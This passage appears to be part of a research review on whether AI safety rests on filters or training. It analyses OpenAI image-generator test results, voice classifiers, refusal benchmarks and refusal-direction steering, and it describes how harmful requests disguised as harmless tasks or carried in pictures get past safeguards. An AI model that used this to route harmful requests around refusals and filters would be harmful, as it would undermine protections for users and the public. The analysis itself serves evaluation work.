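If the grader and the safety reasoning model share a blind spot, images that fall into it never count as violating, and the filters' recall looks better than it is. Ten judgements by the same grader reduce random error but not a shared bias. A filter that blocked every request would have scored 100% in this test, and OpenAI reports no over-refusal rate for Images 2.0, though it did for GPT-4o.

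### Images 2.5: large differences between types of harm

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for Images 2.5 by type of harm but no longer by layer. It again used prompts designed to produce violating images. For Sunburst, the larger of the two generators, 77.0% of results overall were harmless images, 21.9% were blocks, and 1.09% were violating images shown to the user.

The last column of the next table adds the second and third outcomes. This sum is the highest share of prompts that could have produced a violating image with the filters off, assuming the harmless images would have stayed harmless.

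| Type of harm (Sunburst) | Harmless image | Blocked | Violating image shown | Upper limit without filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 89.6% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 27.1% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 23.4% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 16.9% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 15.4% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 13.1% |
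| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 12.3% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 9.6% |

(A ninth group of miscellaneous harms came out close to the overall figures.)

The block rates for sexual content and hate were near opposite extremes, at 89.1% and 11.9% of prompts, but users would have seen violating images about equally rarely in both categories. Premise 2 looks weak for hate, because even if every blocked prompt would have produced a violating image, the generator would have produced one for no more than about one prompt in eight. For sexual content, premise 2 could be true to a large extent.

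It could also be false, because the generator might not have fulfilled every prompt that was blocked. OpenAI's middle outcome, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", covers any prompt that the moderation stack blocked so that no image appeared. This includes prompts that never reached the generator, although the name suggests that it had already drawn a violating image. Explicit sexual requests are easy to recognise from their wording, so the input filters may have stopped most of them. The generator might also have drawn something tamer, since OpenAI filtered the generator's training data for explicit material. Without filters, the rate for sexual prompts could be almost anywhere between 0.52% and 89.6%.

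A rough comparison with the earlier test suggests that, across all types of harm, most blocked prompts would have produced violating images. When OpenAI reran Images 2.0 as a baseline in September, the upper limit was 24.7%. In April, when OpenAI let the generator finish, the same product produced violating images for 22.0% of prompts in instant mode. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the two sets of prompts were the same or which mode the baseline used, and the residual rates differ (1.64% in September, 0.87% in April). The comparison also can't be made for sexual content alone.

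The harmless images are also hard to interpret, because some may come from training that steers the generator away from harmful pictures and others from prompts that failed to convey the harmful request. For example, a hateful prompt may rely on a coded phrase, and a generator that hasn't learned its meaning will draw the words literally. A more capable generator might recognize the meaning and produce a harmful image.

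OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes Flare, the other generator, as smaller than Sunburst, with lower image quality. Flare produced harmless images slightly more often than Sunburst (79.4%) but also had a slightly higher residual rate (1.41%). The higher share of harmless images could again reflect either better alignment or a poorer understanding of the prompts. OpenAI tested each generator for statistical significance only against Images 2.0, so the differences between Flare and Sunburst may be due to chance.

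Compared with Images 2.0, both new generators produced significantly more harmless images and significantly fewer blocks. None of the changes in the residual rate was significant, including Sunburst's overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. The results resemble those for instant and thinking mode, where the system produced less for the filters to catch but users were hardly any safer.

Some of the categories are also small. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each, but the percentages are consistent with 39 prompts for extremism and 193 for sexual content. If so, the 0.52% for sexual content represents one image, and the true rate for extremism could be several percent despite the reported 0.00%. The test also predates animated output, which ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) describes as a new feature of the November release.

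### A harm for which OpenAI relies on the filter

For biological weapons, OpenAI's cards describe a filter but no corresponding training of the generator. While testing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to get it to draw material, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to check the results. In a few cases, the expert found them accurate enough that they might help. In response, OpenAI wrote an image version of its biological safety policy, which the safety reasoning model applies to every input and output.

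This is direct evidence that the generator can produce such content, which is part of what premise 2 asserts. How often it would do so is unknown. OpenAI tested the filter on 772 images of this kind and describes its recall and precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) as comparable to those of its text filters, but gives neither figure. An evaluator who accepts almost no images of this kind would have to call the filter indispensable, however good the generator's average figures are.

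For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested capability differently, by having the generators write their reasoning and a final answer inside a picture. Neither generator reached the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, but OpenAI kept the filter as a precaution.

### GPT-4o's voice safeguards

In 2024, OpenAI combined training with an output filter for GPT-4o's voice mode. In rare cases during testing, the model had imitated the user's voice without being asked. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model on example answers in a few preset voices made with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts the model off if the voice isn't the selected preset.

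In OpenAI's internal tests, its voice classifier had 100% recall, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Image filters perform far worse, probably because comparing a voice with a short approved list is a much narrower task than judging whether a picture breaks a policy. The test recordings included human speakers and other preset voices as well as real slips by the model, so the results measure the classifier's accuracy, not how often the trained model slips. OpenAI gives no figure for those slips and describes them only as "rare".

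If the classifier catches every unsafe output, training the model doesn't stop any more of them from reaching users. Dropping the training would still be a mistake, because each unsafe output ends the conversation, and a model that produced them often would be useless.

For other risks in the same product, OpenAI relied on either a filter or training. It guarded against erotic and violent speech with a filter that checked a transcript of the user's words. It lists only training as the safeguard against identifying strangers by their voices, and it published figures comparing an early version of the model with the released one. The early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Correct answers to allowed requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%. The early version already had some safety training,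 so the comparison understates the total effect of training. But it shows that a closed multimodal model can refuse nearly all disallowed requests of one kind with no filter listed for that risk, and without the rise in over-refusal that came with the chat model's refusals in image generation.

OpenAI also found that refusals learned in text carried over to speech. It converted its text safety tests into spoken requests and graded transcripts of the answers. The model avoided unsafe output in 95% of the text cases and 93% of the spoken ones, and over-refusal was about the same in both. A spoken refusal uses the same words as a written one, so the model had little new to learn, whereas an image generator has no existing refusal to reuse.

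## What outside benchmarks show about blocks and refusals

Outside researchers cannot switch off a provider's filters, but they can send harmful requests to a closed system and sort the responses into blocks, trained refusals and answers. If blocks are rare, the filters can add only a little to the safety that comes from training.

### Telling a block from a trained refusal

Lee and colleagues tested four tasks that ask for an image and three that ask for text. They counted errors and empty responses as blocks. To find trained refusals, they searched the first 20 characters of each reply for phrases such as "i cannot", "sorry" and "as an ai".

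This search would miss a reply that opens with "That is not something I can help with" and count it as an ordinary answer. Lee and colleagues checked the replies by hand and report that their phrases covered every trained refusal. But the method can't attribute a safe completion to training, because the reply may contain no refusal phrase. A count of GPT-5's refusals therefore understates the effect of its training.

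In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how text models word their refusals. They had GPT-5.5 read each reply in full and decide whether it delivered what the user wanted. Its decision matched the human judgment for 95 of 100 replies. They recorded a block when the provider's API returned an empty response or a flag showing that a safety system had stopped the response.

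Both methods would misclassify a filter's block as a trained refusal if the filter returned a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that." However, a stock sentence doesn't prove that a filter was involved. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model for which Li and colleagues recorded no blocks, gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, compared with 92% for GPT-4o.

### Harmful requests in text

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful text prompts to each of 16 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning. About two-thirds of the prompts came from an existing refusal benchmark and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. The models complied at least partly in 21% of cases and wrote a refusal in 77%. A provider's filter blocked the other 2%.

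The next table gives the counts for each model without reasoning. Some rows add up to slightly less than 200 because GPT-5.5 could not classify every reply.

| Model | Complied fully or partly | Blocked | Declined in a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 157 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 176 |
| GPT-5.3 | 24 | 0 | 175 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29 | 0 | 169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34 | 7 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 6 | 171 |
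| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 19 | 110 |
| Grok 4.20 | 40 | 19 | 141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 16 | 0 | 183 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open) | 45 | 0 | 154 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 63 | 0 | 136 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 71 | 0 | 126 |

Only five of these models showed signs of a provider filter: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, the two newer Claude models and GPT-5, which had a single block. The other closed models may have had filters that none of the 200 prompts triggered. Llama-3.1-8B showed no sign of a filter but declined more often than any other model.

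The closed models, including the reasoning versions, produced 58 blocks and 1,605 trained refusals. Training therefore accounts for about 97% of the requests these systems stopped.

Li and colleagues kept only prompts that Llama Guard 3, Meta's openly released safety classifier, had labelled unsafe. A provider that used Llama Guard 3 as its input filter would presumably have blocked all 200. The commercial filters blocked few of them, so they evidently cover a narrower range of harms, or block only when the evidence of harm is stronger, and leave most harmful text requests to the model.

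Filters could still be indispensable for particular harms. Li and colleagues tested ten prompts about indiscriminate weapons, and Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the ones they could score, which excludes blocked requests. If several of Opus's six blocks fell in this category, its filter provided much of the protection there, though the model might have declined some of the same requests if they had reached it.

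### Two different results for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Both studies found that GPT-5's text refusals came mostly from training, but their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ. Lee and colleagues found mostly blocks, whereas Li and colleagues counted 110 trained refusals and 19 blocks.

The prompts may explain the difference. Li and colleagues mostly used openly harmful requests. Lee and colleagues disguised theirs as harmless-sounding tasks, such as expanding a summary into a full email that turns out to be a phishing message. A model trained to judge requests may start writing because the task appears harmless, and an output filter can then recognise the harmful result.

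The 20-character search could also have contributed. Li and colleagues report that 68% of Gemini's refusals mentioned its role or its nature as an AI, and 13% gave an explanation before declining. In such replies, the refusal may come too late for the search to find it. Lee and colleagues' manual check should have caught these refusals, so the prompts seem the more likely explanation. If so, the same system can rely mainly on training to refuse openly harmful text requests and mainly on filters to block disguised ones.

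### Blocks when the task is to classify harmful content

A benchmark can also record very few blocks because its requests are allowed. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 short videos as harmful or safe. Across the GPT and Gemini models they tested, 82 of 40,828 responses (0.2%) were blocked or empty. The highest rate was 0.50%, for Gemini 3 Pro on videos. Sharshar and colleagues did not count trained refusals.

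These figures provide little evidence of how the same systems treat harmful requests. The prompts gave the model the role of a safety classifier or rater, and a correct answer was a label with a short reason. An output filter therefore had no harmful content to withhold, and blocking the request would have been over-refusal.

Gemini 3 Pro's input filters blocked 18 images, so they stopped at most about 0.6% of the 2,948 memes that human annotators had labelled harmful. Either the filters took the instruction into account, or offensive memes didn't reach their threshold.

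Sharshar and colleagues partly blame stricter safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro's lower scores compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their own counts don't support this. Gemini 3 Pro had only nine more image blocks, while its accuracy on English memes was about five points lower, or nearly 190 memes.

### Requests for images

Lee and colleagues define the non-harmful rate as the share of prompts that the system either refuses or answers with harmless output. GPT-5 had a higher rate than Gemini-2.5 in all seven tasks, and Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to refusals. They divide the refusals into blocks and trained refusals for every task, but present the results in a bar chart rather than a table.

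Their other scores allow an estimate of the total refusal rate. A refusal scores 0, a harmless output 1 and a harmful output 2 or 3, depending on severity. If h is the share of harmful outputs and A is the average score, the refusal rate is between 1 + h − A (if every harmful output scored 2) and 1 + 2h − A (if every one scored 3). It also can't be below zero or above 1 − h. Rounding and grading errors could move these limits by a percentage point or two.

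| Task | GPT-5 harmful | GPT-5 refused | Gemini-2.5 harmful | Gemini-2.5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from text | 26.4% | 48–74% | 44.0% | 12–56% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 33–62% | 51.6% | 0–31% |
| Combining images | 34.8% | 8–43% | 43.5% | 0–25% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 34–66% | 53.9% | 0–35% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 59–65% | 36.4% | 1–38% |
| Text from a written request shown as an image | 5.5% | 63–69% | 26.5% | 23–50% |
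| Text from an image and a question | 12.7% | 31–43% | 36.0% | 0–30% |

Refusals made up roughly two-thirds of GPT-5's non-harmful results when it answered text with text, but at most half when it answered a question about an image. Lee and colleagues' statement therefore doesn't hold equally well for every task.

When GPT-5 generated images from text, about 74% of the results were non-harmful. Refusals accounted for at least 48 of those 74 percentage points, and all the refusals were blocks. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, by contrast, harmless pictures outnumbered blocks by more than three to one. The two tests used different products and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other.

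The image tasks may have shown no trained refusals only because the requests went straight to the image generator, with no chat model to decline them. Lee and colleagues describe a "unified API endpoint" for GPT-5, but that doesn't establish whether a chat model handled the image requests. For Gemini-2.5, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures, so the results don't show how a single model behaves in both media.

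The benchmark's design may also have lowered Gemini's block rate in the editing tasks. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to draw the input pictures and dropped any test case for which it refused, so every input picture had already passed Google's filters once. This can't explain the whole gap between the models, since GPT-5 also had fewer harmful results than Gemini when the input was only text.

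### Similar refusal rates, different pictures

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5 on 315 openly harmful image prompts. Each model refused about 21% of the prompts, but Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. XSafeAI's description of the two models is based on this study.

The report's summary gives higher safe rates for the same test, 60.00% and 47.94%. These match 189 and 151 safe results out of 315, so the summary probably counts every prompt equally. The lower rates are averages from a chart of results by type of harm, and probably give each of the eight types equal weight. Nano Banana Pro leads by about 12 points on either measure.

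The report counts refusals as safe in this test. Subtracting them leaves harmless pictures for about 31% of prompts with Nano Banana Pro and 19% with Seedream. The two models refused at about the same rate overall, so most of the difference comes from what they drew. Nano Banana Pro, or a hidden component that rewrites its prompts, more often softened the scene, while Seedream showed the pattern Ma and colleagues call "block-or-leak".

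Their results on prompts designed to get past safeguards show this pattern more clearly. The next table gives the harder of two such tests.

| Type of harm | Model | Refused | Harmful image | Harmless image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Nudity | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Violence and gore | Nano Banana Pro | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Violence and gore | Seedream 4.5 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
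| Hate | Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Hate | Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 84% | 5% |

Seedream often refused prompts for nudity and violence, and it produced fewer harmful images in those categories than Nano Banana Pro did. It rarely refused hate prompts, and most of the images it produced for them were harmful. The report's summary ranks the two models by adversarial score, with Nano Banana Pro at 54.00% and Seedream at 19.67%, but these scores count only harmless images and give no credit for refusals. With refusals included, the averages in this table are about 72% for Nano Banana Pro and 62% for Seedream, a much smaller gap.

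Nano Banana Pro's results for nudity are hard to explain by filters alone. It refused 2% of the prompts and produced a harmless image for 73%. Some of the harmless images may have come from prompts too indirect to convey the harmful idea, but Seedream produced a harmless image for only 30% of the same prompts.

### Inferring the layer from a safety score

Ma and colleagues also tested models that take images as input and answer in text. On three sets of prompts designed to get past safeguards, GPT-5.2 had an average safe rate of 97.24%, Grok 4.1 Fast 68.34% and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 58.68%. They also ran ordinary harmful prompts and text-only tests. From all these results, they infer that GPT-5.2's safety is "internalized at a semantic and reasoning level", while Grok 4.1 Fast relies heavily on "lightweight or surface-level filtering".

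The scores for models that answer in text don't show whether safety comes from filters or from the model's own training, because refusals and harmless answers both count as safe. A system that blocked every request would have scored 100%, even if its model had learned nothing about safety. Grok's low score shows that its safeguards let many unsafe responses through, but a weakly trained model with no filter could have scored the same.

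Ma and colleagues also see a sign of shallow guardrails in Grok's safe rate on requests with pictures, which was almost the same for ordinary harmful prompts (67.97%) as for those designed to get past safeguards (68.34%). But GPT-5.2's rate rose by more, from 92.14% to 97.24%, and they interpret that as robustness. In text-only tests, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 91.59% to 54.26%, a larger drop than Grok's from 66.60% to 46.39%. They even describe one of GPT-5.2's failures as the model treating safety as "an external constraint".

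A model can score high on safety without having a safeguard. Lee and colleagues tested Show-o, a small open model, with harmful requests written out as images, and it produced no harmful text. They saw no sign of a safety filter or refusals in any of the open models. They suspect that such models often seem safe on complex tasks because they don't understand the instructions.

The conclusion about GPT-5.2 may still be right. In the two studies that separated filter blocks from the model's own refusals, most or nearly all of the text refusals by its close relatives, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, came from training rather than from a filter. The claim about Grok has less support. Li and colleagues tested a different version, Grok 4.20, which declined 141 text requests itself, while a filter blocked 19.

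### What the counts allow for text and for images

Filters add at most a little protection against openly harmful text requests. The closed models in Li and colleagues' study complied at least partly with 16.5% of the prompts. Without the filters that produced visible blocks, only the 58 blocked prompts could have ended differently, so the rate could have risen to at most 19.4%. This is evidence against the view that safety on such requests rests mainly on filters. Lee and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that filters matter more for harmful requests disguised as harmless tasks.

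For images, the range of possible harmful shares without filters is much wider. GPT-5 produced a harmful image for 26.4% of Lee and colleagues' text prompts, and its filters blocked at least another 48%. Without the filters, the harmful share could have stayed at 26.4% if the generator had drawn something harmless for every blocked prompt, or risen to about 75% or more if it had drawn what the user asked for. Premise 2 could therefore be true or false for this system. To narrow the range, testers would have to let the generator finish the blocked requests, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0.

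## Whether safety training is thinner for images than for text

Premise 3, that safety training is thinner for images than for text, could refer to the images a model generates or the images it takes as input. The evidence on generated images is mostly indirect, such as the separate image pipeline that Peng and colleagues describe in open models. Researchers have studied image inputs much more closely, so the tests below concern models that take in an image and answer in text.

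For these models, "thin" could mean any of three things that researchers can measure:

- The model gives fewer safe answers when the same request arrives as a picture, or partly as one.
- The model misses harm that arises only from the picture and the text together.
- Inside the model, harmful requests with pictures trigger the signal for refusal less reliably than the same requests in text.

A model might refuse a harmful instruction printed in a photograph but still miss a danger that depends on reading the photograph and the question together.

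### The same request in words and in pictures

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the first kind of thinness fairly directly in *SafeMT*. They took harmful questions with pictures from an existing benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, and replaced each picture with a detailed description written by another model. Every open model they compared, except Llama 3.2 90B Vision, gave a larger share of safe answers with the descriptions than with the pictures. They present the comparison only as a chart, and it includes no closed models.

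The difference is unlikely to come from the topic, because the question stays the same and only the form of the picture's content changes. But a description can make the harm plainer than the picture did, since the model that wrote it has already interpreted the picture. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how well the tested models interpret images.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain the Llama exception. Architecture alone can't account for it, because the smaller Llama 3.2 11B Vision has the same basic design and followed the general pattern. In their main test, the 90B model also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to single questions with pictures, at 10.7%, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o and 17.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, despite any filters their providers were running.

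Zhang and colleagues measured refusals on 972 pairs of harmful requests from the same benchmark. Each pair had a text version and a version that moved part of the request into a picture.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (open) | 41.56% | 0.62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (open) | 30.35% | 4.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open) | 82.00% | 49.79% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (open) | 76.23% | 49.28% |
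| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 83.02% | 57.00% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (closed) | 69.03% | 46.91% |

The direction of the change is the same for all six models, but its size is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues later tested their own remedy, they retested the unmodified open models on 772 of the 972 picture requests. LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.39% of these, or about 196, whereas the 0.62% in the table amounts to six refusals in the whole set. The grading or the settings must have changed between the two measurements. In the later figures, LLaVA-NeXT refused almost as often with pictures (29.15%) as it had with text, while Qwen2.5-VL still refused less often with pictures (36.53%) than with text.

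A fall in refusals can also overstate the fall in safety, because a model may answer harmlessly without refusing. In the later measurement, a Meta safety classifier judged 86% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers harmless, more than twice its refusal rate. It judged 90% of Llama 3.2 11B Vision's answers harmless. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share of harmless answers when the same requests were given as text, so the drop in safe answers could be much smaller than the drop in refusals.

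To check whether the picture versions were simply vaguer, they had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each request. The models judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent. However, their instructions mention only the text half of the picture version. In some pairs, that half just asks for steps to perform "this activity", which the picture names, so it is unclear how a judge could have recognised the intent.

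In a second, more convincing check of answers where the open models didn't refuse, between 83% and 98% dealt at least partly with the harmful request. The models had usually understood what the user wanted, although LLaVA-NeXT fully answered the request in only a quarter of these cases.

Some closed systems may show no such drop. In Ma and colleagues' tests with ordinary harmful prompts, GPT-5.2 responded safely about as often to prompts with pictures as to text prompts, though the two sets of prompts differed.

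### Harm that depends on the picture

A benchmark can include pictures and still test little more than a model's response to text. If a user shows a photograph of a gun and asks how to shoot someone with it, the model can refuse without using the photograph, because the text alone reveals the harm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this problem visual leakage in *VLSBench*.

The paper defines leakage with a safety classifier J, which labels an input safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair of text T and image I has leakage if J(T, I) = J(T), meaning the classifier reaches the same verdict without the image. The paper applies this test to four older benchmarks, using Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision as the classifier. Fewer than 1% of all the pairs in each benchmark were labeled unsafe with the image but safe without it.

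This result covers only the harm that the classifier recognised, and in one of the four benchmarks it labelled only 31% of the pairs unsafe. If it was poor at combining pictures with text, it would have missed the pairs that don't leak. The examples that Hu and colleagues print show clear leakage, but the true share of leaking pairs may be lower than their figures suggest.

Leakage matters for premise 3 because it makes text training look sufficient. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on text-only safety examples. Its safe rate on SafeBench, one of the older benchmarks, rose from 50.6% to 96.4%, close to the 99.2% it reached after fine-tuning on pairs of pictures and text. On VLSafe, another older benchmark, text-only training did slightly better than training with pictures (99.6% against 96.0%). Safety training in text therefore carries over to requests with pictures, as long as the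 words reveal the harm.

To test the other case, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench from 2,241 pairs of pictures and questions. For each picture, they had GPT-4o rewrite a harmful question until it sounded neutral, then removed pairs that no longer matched or were no longer harmful. In one example, a picture of drugs and syringes comes with a question about getting fast results from "this equipment". In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro responded safely to 49.78% of the pairs and GPT-4o to 21.43%. Providers have since replaced both models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Models trained on text alone did worse on VLSBench than models trained on pairs of pictures and text, and this finding may stay relevant longer.

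In many VLSBench pairs, however, the picture is alarming by itself, so a model can succeed by judging the picture and ignoring the question. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,801 pairs by how openly the picture and the text each reveal the harmful intent, with three levels for each. About one-ninth of the pairs are a harder kind of case, in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone and become dangerous only in combination.

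The next table gives results over all nine combinations for seven of the 17 models tested. "Thinking" means the model reasoned before answering.

| Model | Weights | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 11.31% | 77.95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | Closed | 11.87% | 75.86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 12.80% | 75.76% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Open | 14.68% | 71.27% |
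| o4-mini | Closed | 15.32% | 71.91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking | Closed | 34.42% | 64.13% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | Open | 55.62% | 25.05% |

Models generally refused less often as the text became less harmful. Most did markedly worse when harmless text was paired with an image that was also harmless, or with one that showed something dangerous without explaining it. The Claude models did best.

But pairing a harmless image with harmless text tests the model's understanding as well as its safety training. When the text was harmless, 93% of answers were relevant with an openly harmful picture and 50.8% with a neutral one. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure to work out the intent behind the combination. Even thorough safety training gives a model no reason to refuse a request it doesn't understand. Better vision and reasoning might help such a model recognise the danger, or might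 make its harmful answers more useful.

Three models ran this benchmark both with and without reasoning before answering, and all three gave harmful answers more often when they reasoned. The rate rose from 12.8% to 14.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 14.7% to 43.7% for Llama 3.2 11B Vision. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, however, thinking mode produced fewer violations, which the company attributed to safe-completion training. The effect of reasoning may therefore depend on whether the developer trained the model to reason about safety.

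### How researchers extract a refusal direction

The third kind of thinness concerns the inside of the model. As a model processes a request, each of its layers turns the input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Several research groups have found that one direction in this space of numbers has a strong influence on whether the model refuses. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, extract it from text in four steps:

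1. They give the model harmless and harmful written requests, and keep the harmless ones that it answers and the harmful ones that it refuses.
2. At each layer, they record the activations at the last position of the input, just before the model begins its reply.
3. They average the activations of the refused requests and subtract the average for the answered ones.
4. They scale the result to length 1, which leaves only a direction.

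The refusal direction is d̂ = d / ‖d‖, where d = μ(refused) − μ(answered) and μ is the average of the model's activations over each group of requests. For a new input with activations h, the product h · d̂ measures how far the model's state lies along that direction. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but if a model had only two, averaging (5, 2) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones, the direction would be (1, 0), and an input at (4, 7) would score 4.

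A direction with a high score might accompany refusals without causing them. To check, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes, a technique called steering. D'Incà and colleagues replace the activation h with h + α(h · d̂)d̂, where α sets the strength. If h already points partly toward refusal, this pushes it further that way.

The method needs access to the activations, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. It also doesn't require harmful pictures, so researchers can test whether a direction learned entirely from text works for images.

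### A refusal mechanism that pictures often fail to trigger

Zhang and colleagues examined that question in the four open models from their refusal test. They extracted a direction from written requests, choosing the layer where harmless and refused requests differed most. For each of 20 harmless inputs, they searched for the smallest shift along that direction that turned an answer into a refusal, and took the median as the threshold.

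They then applied a push of that size to 50 harmless requests with pictures. To check that the direction of the push mattered, they also pushed the activations the opposite way and at a right angle to the refusal direction.

| Model | Refused after push toward refusal | Refused after opposite push | Refused after sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78% | 6% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 68% | 8% | 18% |
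| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 82% | 0% | 0% |

A direction learned from text can thus make these models refuse requests that include pictures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding vision left the refusal mechanism intact.

Without any push, harmful requests with pictures crossed the threshold much less often than harmful requests in text:

| Model | Harmful text past the threshold | Harmful picture requests past the threshold |
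|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.89% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 31.79% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91.56% | 42.59% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 88.99% | 51.85% |

The last column is close to the models' refusal rates with pictures in the first measurement, as expected if crossing the threshold causes refusal. It matches the later refusal rates much less closely, especially for LLaVA-1.5, which refused a quarter of the requests although none had crossed the threshold.

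"Intact" also needs qualifying. The direction is the same for text and pictures, but Zhang and colleagues had to estimate a separate threshold for each because the amount of steering needed to produce a refusal differed. Steering a harmless request into a refusal also shows only that the model can still refuse when a picture is present, not that it can tell which pictures are harmful.

D'Incà and colleagues tested that more directly with Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, which they asked to caption safe and unsafe images. At most layers, steering along the text direction made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But it also caused many mistaken refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

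They traced the problem to a shift common to all images. Before any steering, safe and unsafe images both already scored high on the refusal direction, most clearly in Gemma 3. To remove the shift, they fed the models images of random plain colours, averaged the resulting activations and subtracted that average. Afterwards, the unsafe images lay closer to the refused text requests and the safe ones closer to the answered requests. The models had evidently encoded some of the difference between safe and unsafe images, but it was small compared with the effect of including any image.

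The two studies agree that, along the direction learned from text, harmful and harmless inputs with pictures lie much closer together than harmful and harmless text. They seem to differ on where inputs with pictures fall, since harmful picture requests fell short of refusal in Zhang and colleagues' study, while all images shifted toward it in the other. Part of the explanation is that Zhang and colleagues measured each picture request from the average harmless one, which cancelled out any shift common to all pictures.

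If the refusal mechanism exists but pictures rarely trigger it, a small amount of training should fix that. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MMAligner, a training method that moves harmful requests with pictures just past the threshold for refusal and leaves harmless ones where they were. Training on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, which took about six minutes on one graphics processor, raised the four models' average refusal rate on new harmful requests from 38% to 99.8%. Their scores on a general test of visual understanding fell by about one point. After training, the models refused at most 3.3% of harmless requests with pictures, although that check seems to have used only about 60 prompts.

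In another experiment, the researchers froze the language model and the image encoder and trained only the connector, the small component that translates the encoder's output for the language model. This raised the average refusal rate to 71%, with a larger loss of general ability. Since the language model hadn't changed, its refusal behaviour must already have been available.

On everyday safety scenarios from a different benchmark, MMAligner raised refusals only from 24% to 75%, and those percentages could come from just 20 prompts per model. Zhang and colleagues also exclude harms that exist only in pictures, such as sexual images. If the language model never learned to refuse something in text, it has no refusal mechanism for a picture to trigger.

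Premise 3 is therefore largely right about how open models that read pictures behave. But the cause may be that image inputs are weakly connected to the safety training the language model already has, which a developer could fix with little effort.

### From open models to closed ones

A company that sells a closed model may have given it more safety training on images, or may have added filters instead. *DeepSight* (February 2026) compared closed and open models. On text tests, closed models had an average safety score of 0.7262 and open models 0.7162. On multimodal tests, the scores were 0.6000 and 0.5450, so the closed models' lead was more than five times as large.

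Better training and added filters would both produce this pattern. Suppose the scores are shares of safe answers, and each group receives 1,000 multimodal prompts. The open models then give 455 unsafe answers, and at least three kinds of closed system would fit the published score:

| System | Unsafe answers the model produces | Stopped by filters | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 455 | 0 | 0.545 |
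| Closed, better training, no filters | 400 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Closed, same training, some filters | 455 | 55 | 0.600 |
| Closed, worse training, strong filters | 500 | 100 | 0.600 |

The text scores are equally ambiguous. Either the closed models produce 10 fewer unsafe answers per 1,000 than an open model, or they produce the same 284 and their filters stop 10 of them.

The larger lead on multimodal tests doesn't show which explanation is right either. D'Incà and colleagues point out that harmful training data with pictures are harder to collect than harmful text, and a large company may be better able to afford them. That would favour the training explanation. But an output filter could also produce the larger lead, because it reads the model's answer, which is text even when the request includes pictures. If pictures lead a model to answer requests it would have refused as text, some of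 those answers will be plainly harmful and easy for a filter to catch.

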